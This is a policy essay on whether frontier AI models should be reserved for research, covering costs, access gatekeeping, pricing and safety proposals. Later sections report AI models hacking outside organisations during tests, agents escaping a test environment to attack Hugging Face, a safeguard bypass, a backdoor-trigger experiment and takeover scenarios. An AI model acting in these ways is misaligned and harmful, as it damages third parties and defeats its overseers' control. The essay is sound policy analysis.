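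Everyday work currently pays for much of the development of frontier models. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. A rule that reserved frontier models for research would cut off many of these programmers. Customer service grew from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October, but Ramp considers it a good candidate for cheaper models.

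Governments would have to spend a great deal to replace these sales. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that metered use brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a full year's sales would be nearly three times the US National Science Foundation's budget of about $9 billion. A government might fund one training run as it funds a particle accelerator. But Raffel cites an estimate that training costs grow fivefold a year, which would turn a $10 billion bill into $250 billion in two years. Publicly funded frontier models would probably have to improve more slowly.

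Research customers could not make up the difference at ordinary token prices. At roughly $20,000 per solved problem, OpenAI would have earned about $14 million from all 722 of the mathematical manuscripts it released in October. Developers would need a share of what discoveries are worth, as OpenAI's Sarah Friar has proposed for fields such as drug discovery. But a new drug can take many years to earn anything, and developers have to pay for training immediately.

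A company could instead keep its strongest model for research and sell smaller models distilled from it. Epoch AI thinks running models is probably profitable before research and development costs. But sales of cheap models might not cover those costs, especially if a rival sold a frontier model to the customers who pay most. Even with broad sales, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Freedom Bunker.

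### Fixed roles or different dates?

For tasks with a natural limit, smaller models mostly gain the same abilities as the largest ones, but later. A spreadsheet request that only a frontier model can handle in December 2026 will probably be manageable for open-weight models by the middle of 2027. If Epoch AI's estimate for consumer hardware still holds, a model running on a gaming computer will be able to handle it by the end of 2027. A company still sending such requests to the newest frontier model in 2028 would be wasting money.

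Frontier models as a group keep their advantage in research for longer, but no individual model does. Barreto and Price solved Erdős problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Muse Spark, which Meta released four months after GPT-5.2, scores 155 and is one of the cheap models now used for everyday work. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error, and a similar score doesn't prove that Muse Spark could have solved the problem. But a rule written in December 2025 to reserve models of GPT-5.2 Pro's ability for research would have covered an everyday assistant by April. A rule that reserved whichever models were strongest at the time would avoid this, but each new generation would need funding before cheaper versions of it could earn any money.

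## Who would be able to use the strongest models?

If the strongest models are reserved for research, someone has to decide who counts as a researcher. During 2026, developers restricted access to frontier models mostly by institution, the US government restricted it mostly by nationality and security work, and some people could not afford the models. None of these factors reliably predicts who will make the next discovery.

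### Approval by the developer

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology, to selected customers in April. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved access for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate life sciences research and maintain strong security and governance controls. OpenAI had a reason to screen applicants, because researchers had warned that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

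OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers into which the company now sorts approved organisations. The Research tier, for frontier biology, includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The Discovery tier, for everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, uses an older model under stricter monitoring. Access therefore differs even among scientific users, and OpenAI decides which tier each organisation belongs in. Applicants must describe their organisation's research and intended uses, and prove that they represent it. A separate scheme for individual university labs is open only to those in the United States.

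In July OpenAI announced a much larger programme that gives academics free access to its frontier models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets a target of 10,000 researchers in the summer and 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must belong to a recognised, degree-granting institution with high research activity and describe their current research. Each can invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total, so 100,000 accounts could serve as few as 20,000 research groups. OpenAI estimates that 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week. The full programme would have less than 8% as many users.

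The terms have since narrowed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which covers the application round of 23 November, requires applicants to be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers in a supported country who have published in their field in the past three years. Successful direct applicants receive three seats, including their own, for up to 12 months. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* tells staff that new applicants will join a waitlist and students can't apply independently.

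Affiliations and publications are easy to check, which is a good reason for a company with thousands of applicants to rely on them. But hobbyists and undergraduates produced most of the new AI solutions to Erdős problems until May, and few of them could have applied under these rules. OpenAI writes that the benefits of frontier AI should not go mainly to "a few companies and well-resourced labs", but choosing universities with a high level of research activity favours places that already have resources.

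Free accounts also give academics only the models that OpenAI has released, not the internal models behind the company's best-known proofs.

A rule that gave scientists the strongest model would also cover a lot of ordinary work. Among the heaviest academic users, only about 7% of requests are for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, and OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-priced model, for "everyday research". The rule might also exclude a hospital engineer who has one hard problem.

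### Withdrawal by the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for advanced AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

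A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend against hackers.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

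Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A White House official, however, told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

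The government let some organisations regain access before others. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays reports that there were about 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

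Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter. More than 99% of the time, it blocks the method Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so a security researcher with a legitimate but suspicious-looking question gets the weaker model, which is the reverse of the usual routing.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users". The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Even a twelve-day delay is costly if, as Dean Ball argues, developers recover much of their training costs in the first few months of sales.

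The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. He worries that secret approval could lead to favouritism. For example, officials could treat one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other.

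Conner's example is hypothetical, but officials who approved laboratories in secret could favour some universities in the same way. The June controls also show how poorly such a rule can suit science. A foreign mathematician at an American university would have lost access because of their passport. Anthropic could not check passports quickly, so all the mathematician's American colleagues would have lost access too. A developer that had to verify every user's research status overnight would face the same difficulty.

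### What a small budget buys

When access depends on price, anybody who can pay can use a model without applying. That helped the two friends who solved Erdős problem 728 with a model on general sale. But price is still a barrier, and the developer controls it. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in ordinary subscriptions for one week, up to half of a customer's usage limit, and then offered it to those customers only through paid usage credits.

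The table shows how many office jobs a person could buy for $20 if each job needs 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The GPT-5.6 prices are from June and the other two are from September.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Jobs for $20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | 182 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | 364 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | 909 |
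| Muse Spark | $1.25 / $4.25 | 952 |

Someone with $20 a month could run about three jobs a day on GPT-6 Astra, or about thirty on Luna. Research can cost far more. At Astra's price, Anthropic's search for a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis would use up more than six years of that budget.

A price can sort questions by importance well within one company, which pays for all of them, but not between organisations. A bank will pay 20 cents for an answer worth $5, while a doctoral student who has used up a monthly budget of $20 won't, even if the student's question matters much more. Free academic accounts partly correct this for the academics who qualify.

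### Computing power, data and staff

Many scientists would struggle to make full use of advanced AI even if every model were free. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) presents evidence that many lack computing power. In a survey by the journal Nature, only 10% of scientists had state-of-the-art computing hardware, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or less. Only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power for complex AI work, and the rest rely on limited free tools. They wait about six days to complete one round of an experiment that takes 30 minutes in a G7 country.

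Those figures describe the machines that scientists use to train and run their own models. A researcher who sends questions to OpenAI's servers needs only an internet connection and some money, so access to a frontier model could make up for part of the shortage. It might help a poorly equipped team more than a well-equipped one. If a good model chose experiments well enough to cut a project from 20 rounds to ten, a team that needs six days per round would save two months, while a team that needs 30 minutes would save five hours. Giving the strongest models to the best-equipped laboratories first could therefore delay access for the teams that would save the most time.

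A model can't so easily supply missing data. Channing and Ghosh describe an attempt to combine nine files from a public archive of cancer images. It took 329.5 hours over six months, and the team found only 41 fields that at least three of the files shared. A large institute can employ someone to do this, but a small one often can't. Cheap AI may reduce the burden, since matching columns across datasets is similar to the paper-checking that Benjamin Dichter's company gave to a model. But a model can't clean up measurements that a hospital never made or won't share.

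Universities are also losing the people who know how to use these systems. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, edited a collection of essays on AI and science. In its introduction, *Introductory Notes* (2026), he reports concern about a brain drain from academic and national laboratories to private companies, where most frontier AI research now takes place. He does not measure the loss.

Channing and Ghosh conclude that a few institutions are getting the benefits of AI for science, and that the main causes are social. For example, universities rarely promote people for assembling a good dataset, even though it may stay useful for decades. They were also sceptical of "AI scientists", but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that part of their paper out of date. Their point about data has held up better. A well-staffed laboratory with good records will probably gain more from a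 model than an understaffed one without them, so giving both the same model could widen the gap between them.

Publishing a model's results can help people who couldn't use the model even if they had access to it. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, and Manyika reports that 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used them. A biologist can look up a structure without a powerful computer or a specialist in machine learning. This is a strong example for people who favour dividing the work, though the benefit depends on the owner giving the results away.

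### Cheap models as a way in

For most people, the realistic alternative to a small model is no model. The United Nations University has made this argument about lower-income countries. A rural clinic can use AI routinely if it can afford thirty answers a day, but has to ration it if it can afford only three. A model that runs on the clinic's own laptop also works when the internet is down.

If a clinic uses a small model to draft appointment reminders, a nurse will notice and correct its mistakes. If the model recommends doses and nobody on site can check them, cheap access might harm patients. Small models are therefore safest where users already know the work, but the places with the fewest specialists need the most help.

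Companies in rich countries are choosing cheap models too, and many of these are Chinese. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that the top five models by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering software developers hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Businesses can use such models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

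OpenRouter's customers have sought out alternatives, so its rankings overstate how widely these models have spread. Few of the businesses in Ramp's data use platforms that offer these models. The investor's 95% figure is a guess about the future.

Open-weight models also reduce the power of all three gatekeepers. Once a company has downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it and a government can't switch it off with an export order like the one in June. The company still has to pay for hardware, and the largest open-weight models need a lot of it. The developer may also decide to keep the next version closed.

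### Small public versions of frontier models

Outside researchers who want to study a frontier model, rather than use it, may need a small, openly licensed version instead. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law that would make every company that releases a frontier model also publish a small "analog" of it, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data and then on the large model's outputs. It would have to release the analog within one to three months, under a licence that lets anyone use it for research.

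Upadhyay and colleagues rely on evidence that corrections found in a small model also work in larger ones. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave almost every time it appeared. They suppressed the behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters by changing its internal activity. After they translated this change for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

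The larger of those models was only six times the size of the smaller one. Another experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite moved similar changes from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model, so the law would depend on transfer across a much wider gap than either experiment tested.

The proposal estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. That seems too low if the analog has to learn from all the same data. The estimate includes 5,700 hours of chip time for the main training, which is enough for roughly 170 billion tokens on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Training on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million. A company that spends billions on its frontier models could easily afford that too, so the argument still holds.

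An analog can help outsiders study how a family of models represents ideas, or test a method of removing an unwanted behaviour, but it can't show whether the large model can do something the small one can't. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour unique to frontier models may never appear in an analog. A mathematician attempting a hard conjecture, or a critic checking a company's claims about what its best model can prove, would therefore need access to the large model itself.

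### A gain or a ceiling?

Whether someone benefits from a smaller model depends first on what they would otherwise have. A clinic with no AI gains from a small model, however good other people's models are. But a programmer who now pays for GPT-6 Astra would lose from a rule that left only small models on sale. The clinic can already buy a cheap small model without such a rule, so reserving the largest models for research would have to bring some other benefit to justify the programmer's loss.

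The harm from unequal access also depends on whether people are competing. A nurse who gets a correct answer is no worse off because a company elsewhere has a stronger model. But a small laboratory racing a large one to the same result is worse off if the large one has a stronger model, and so is a tenant whose landlord's lawyers have a better system.

If open-weight models stay about half a year behind the strongest models, most people would soon have what researchers have now. But reserving the strongest models for research might lengthen that delay, because developers of cheap models could no longer buy those models' outputs for distillation. The delay would matter less if researchers published what they found, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold's predictions, and more if companies sold discoveries exclusively, as Cunningham expects.

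The most important factor may be whether people can send a hard question to a stronger model. Today a teacher whose cheap model fails can pay 20 cents to try GPT-6 Astra. Under a strict reserve, the teacher would have to apply for approval, and few people would do that for one question. The reserve could let cheap models forward the questions they fail on, which would remove most of this restriction, but the strongest models would then be doing everyday work again.

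## Is it safer to keep the strongest models for research?

Keeping the strongest models inside laboratories would make them much harder for the public to misuse. But someone could still steal them, and the laboratories could still use them for research on AI itself, which worries safety writers most. None of the main safety proposals separates research from everyday work. Some would let the public use very capable models for most purposes and restrict only the use of AI to build stronger AI.

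### Where the proposals draw the line

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a narrow restriction in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. An international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that use more computation than some high threshold and aim at an AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. Companies could train any other model, however large. MacAskill singles out AI research because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research. Society would then have little time to respond, and a small lead could become a decisive advantage.

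MacAskill offers two ways to enforce the monopoly. The law could require companies to get permission for every run above the threshold, and grant it only if they accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, it could ban the dangerous systems without a permission process, much as it bans fraud. MacAskill thinks enforcement is feasible because few companies can afford such large runs, so supervisors could work inside each one. He would also use subsidies, prizes and advance purchase agreements to speed up helpful AI, such as systems that forecast events or find treaties that benefit both sides.

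The threshold would have to be lowered often. If training methods keep improving 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a dangerous model that takes exactly the threshold amount of computing to train today would take about 1/22 of that in three years. Many more companies could then train one without breaking the rule.

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes ruling out AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, at least until developers can guarantee its safety. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding bot, a small language model or the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Systems with two of them need careful management. People could still use passive systems that answer questions, and general systems that match human ability without exceeding it. An autonomous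 system would need a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

This rule would probably affect frontier research before office work. PSI's quantum proof came from a general model that worked for three days on a problem open since 2008. That system had something close to all three properties, which a model that drafts a letter on request does not. Aguirre wants human scientists to lead the research, with AI as their tool. He accepts that some cures would come later, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that people can still have the benefits after a wait, while some disasters are permanent.

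*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends limiting AI capability for more than a decade. It presents the plan as a story in which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, describes how it would work. The United States and China trace about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human minds, then use those models, inside data centres designed to prevent escape, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

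Under Plan A, people everywhere could use the models below the ceiling. The main exception is that publicly released AIs "should be bad at AI research", according to a passage quoted by a critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. AI research itself would be open. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that, roughly, anyone could see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The critic welcomes the plan's early step of narrowing the gap between the models that AI companies' staff use and those that everyone else can use. Reserving the strongest models for research would widen that gap.

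The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt all frontier AI development. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes what MIRI would try if it had to use AI for research anyway. A weak model would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would train a second model on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about programming, psychology or strategy. They would stop at the first warning sign, but MIRI thinks the project might find cures for cancer before then. However, it expects any model that keeps improving at medicine to become generally smarter, and it would trust only a handful of people to run the project.

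In MIRI's scheme, the general model does the clerical work because it is weak, and the research model is safer because it knows so little. This is nearly the reverse of keeping the strongest models for research, and it would give up some of the breadth that makes frontier models useful in science. The unit distance proof applied number theory to geometry, and AlphaEvolve makes discoveries by writing programs. AlphaFold, which learned from protein data, is better evidence that a narrow research model can succeed.

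### Harmless uses and dangerous abilities

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that reserving a powerful model for good purposes does not limit the danger. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an AI that would only talk to politicians, to persuade them to ban dangerous AI. It would never control a robot or enter a biology laboratory. But to persuade people who knew its reputation and were on their guard, it would have to predict their reactions in detail and steer them towards its conclusion. An AI that can do this could probably use the same abilities on other problems, including how to escape its operators' control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to an AI trained to drive red cars, which would presumably be able to drive blue ones too.

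Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a program to check. They have not found a convincing example of a theorem that would stop somebody else's AI from causing a disaster. A worldwide ban on all other advanced AI might work, but then the safety would come from the ban rather than the proofs.

This objection to proofs matters for plans to prevent a catastrophe, but ordinary research has a more modest goal, and the theorems of 2026 are worth having even though they don't protect anyone from AI. The objection about persuasion is more relevant to dividing work between models, because a frontier model keeps its other abilities while it does research. PSI's proof came from an early version of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Restricting that model to mathematics would have changed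 the requests it received but not its abilities.

Research is also a poor category for a safety rule because it includes some of the most dangerous uses. Making a virus more infectious is biological research, and building a stronger AI is computer science. A licence for research could allow both but forbid a hospital to use the same model to schedule its nurses. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a much more specific limit, proposed by a group of international scientists in 2024, under which no AI could improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

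A government could exclude AI research from the licence, but the boundary would be hard to draw. A mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices also helps AI developers, even without meaning to. Google used AlphaEvolve for pure mathematics and also to speed up the training of the model that AlphaEvolve runs on. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing a wide spectrum of ways to use AI in AI development. It runs from making chips' arithmetic more efficient, which AI companies have used models to do for years, to a future model that might build its own successor without any human understanding how.

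### Risks inside the laboratory

If only a laboratory's staff can use a model, a criminal can't ask it for help with a virus or a cyberattack. This is a large benefit, and it doesn't depend on a filter that someone might bypass. Other dangers remain, because the model can still act on the outside world during research and testing.

In 2026, models from four companies broke into outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found them in a public repository in the other two. Meta blamed its incident on a mistake in the test setup that gave its Muse model access to the internet.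 Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

Some of these tests were meant to measure hacking, so they probably overstate how often a model would attack anyone during ordinary research. But even a low rate matters if a laboratory runs a model often enough. If each of Claude's three intrusions happened in a separate run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar runs would lead to about 21 intrusions, even if the laboratory never sold the model to customers.

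Theft is also a risk. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and rivals have more reason to steal a model if they can't buy access to it. A company may also have more security weaknesses than outsiders expect. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Many of these may have been minor. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is setting up new computing systems to protect its models' parameters.

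Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Amazon's researchers could find a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards because they had access to the model. When a model stays inside a laboratory, the public has to rely on the company or on inspectors. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check how it trains and uses its models, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes as the first step of his plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully kept the commitment, because complete access is expensive and exposes trade secrets.

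Most importantly, a laboratory can use its best model to build a better one. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If the company released nothing, outsiders might not notice this progress. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated research could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress.

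In a June post relayed by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposes a rule that reverses the idea of reserving the strongest models for research. The laboratory with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't quite follow, since the second-placed laboratory could use the model to overtake the first. But the rule would prevent one company from having both the best model and the fastest means of building a better one. Howard offers the rule to people who want to slow AI's self-improvement, though he doesn't want to slow it himself.

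### Anthropic's measures in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced measures that partly resemble reserving the strongest models for research. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models because, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, its safeguards are not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, remain available.

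The restriction on customers lasts until Anthropic decides that its safeguards are good enough, and it has set no date, while the restriction on its own researchers lasts two weeks. If the release pause lasted six months, those researchers could spend about five and a half months of it using the new model to build its successor. The pause addresses misuse, but it does little about the automated AI research that MacAskill considers the main danger.

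Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

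A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because the laboratory can still use its previous model. Suppose the new model does research s times as fast as the old one. A wait of w days then delays the work by

w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model is twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. If it is only 10% faster, the delay is little more than one day. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when there is most reason for caution.

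Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, has estimated the effects with a much more detailed model. The table shows the median delays. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
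| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because the company's research continues in the meantime. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model delays dangerous abilities more than a single longer pause in training.

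Outsiders also have trouble confirming that Anthropic follows its own rules. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment work and still help the company build a more capable agent. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because Anthropic's October stock market filing mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

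### Do many small systems limit the damage?

Using smaller models for everyday work may also be safer if many organisations run their own systems, because a failure in one should affect fewer people. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a separate system that fails one day in 100. On a typical day, about ten hospitals lose their system and the other 990 can help. If they all depend on one central system that also fails one day in 100, the average number of hospitals affected per day is the same, but all 1,000 are affected on the same day.

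This advantage disappears if the systems fail together. When 1,000 hospitals download the same open-weight model, a malicious instruction hidden in a document may work on every copy. Using different models would give better protection, but the hospitals would have to test and maintain all of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes one scenario in which smaller, cheaper models that run locally bring resilience and wide access, and another in which open systems get out of control and fuel cyberattacks. The scenarios aren't evidence that either outcome is more likely.

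Gatekeepers can't cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous either. Aguirre notes that users can usually remove an open model's safety measures, so he wants strict limits on which powerful models developers may publish. MacAskill raises a related concern about his own plan, that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities.

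A developer can't withdraw a model of any size once its parameters are published. Moonshot can't withdraw the enormous Kimi K3, for example. OpenAI can withdraw Luna, but all of Luna's customers would then lose service at once. A government that wants small models for safety therefore has to decide whether being able to withdraw them matters more than avoiding a single point of failure.

Several systems may also do together what none could do alone. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and each of five specialised models can do only one of them, a different one for each model, with a 90% success rate. In a safety test, no single model would complete the attack, but the five together would complete it 59% of the time. A threshold for the computation in each training run, like MacAskill's, could miss such a group because every model in it might be small.

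The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can coordinate. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and worked together to reach their objective, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a frontier laboratory, so the incident is weak evidence that groups of small models could coordinate this way.

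Aguirre thinks AI might be made safer by building powerful systems from many parts, none of them close to human-level general intelligence, and letting people monitor how the parts work together. This requires somebody to be responsible for the whole system. A diffused system, whose agents belong to different firms, has no single operator, so each firm might supervise its own agent well while nobody notices what the agents are doing together.

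### Time to prepare

Even if powerful abilities eventually spread, a delay can be useful. Open-weight models recently took about half a year to match the frontier, and defenders can use that time to repair software or improve the screening of dangerous biological orders. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an adaptation buffer. On this argument, a government needs to restrict a model only for long enough that the ability does less harm when it becomes common.

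Keeping frontier models off the market might preserve or even lengthen the American lead over Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. They save time by distilling American models and copying methods that have already worked. If American companies held each model back for six more months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it.

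A longer buffer helps only if defenders know they need to prepare. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can break into hospital equipment, keeps it secret for six months and then announces it. If rivals match it 13 months after the training, hospitals have seven months to improve their defences. If the laboratory had released the model immediately and rivals had matched it in six or seven months, hospitals would have had nearly as long. Warning the hospitals at the start would give them the full 13 months.

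Defenders may also need the model itself, which is why Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos 5. An engineer who fixes a hospital's software is doing everyday work, so reserving the model strictly for research would exclude the person best placed to use the extra time. A rule based on preparation would give defenders early access whether or not they do research.

The necessary delay depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may keep the same scanner for ten years. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of them. Lifland thinks that making this risk very small would take many years. He doubts that the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down alone for that long, so he favours an international agreement.

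Governments couldn't keep a ceiling in place forever. Astral Codex Ten explains that after somewhat more than a decade, the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors fail to find could be enough for a secret project to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and methods would also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's computers. The plan is therefore to use the delay within a decade or two, before the agreement collapses or becomes unenforceable.

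### Comparing the risks

The table compares three ways to provide AI. A country could combine them, for example by keeping frontier models in laboratories while letting people download small ones.

| Risk | Frontier models on general sale | Frontier models only in laboratories | Downloaded small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Depends on filters that some users will get round | Low, except by staff or thieves | Users can remove safeguards, but the models are less capable |
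| Loss of control | A faulty model reaches many users, though the developer can withdraw it | Models can attack outsiders during tests or speed up their successors | Single failures are small, but copies can fail together and nobody can recall them |
| Concentration of power | A few developers control access | Highest, because a few people have abilities that nobody else can buy | Lowest |
| Slow defence | Attackers and defenders get new abilities at the same time | Attackers wait longer, but so do defenders without special access | Defenders can afford the models but lack the newest abilities |

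A research reserve protects best against misuse and worst against concentration of power. Plan A tries to limit both. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's aims as slower research, more transparency and power spread across more companies and countries. But governments would inspect nearly all AI computing, which could give them a great deal of power over the people who use it.

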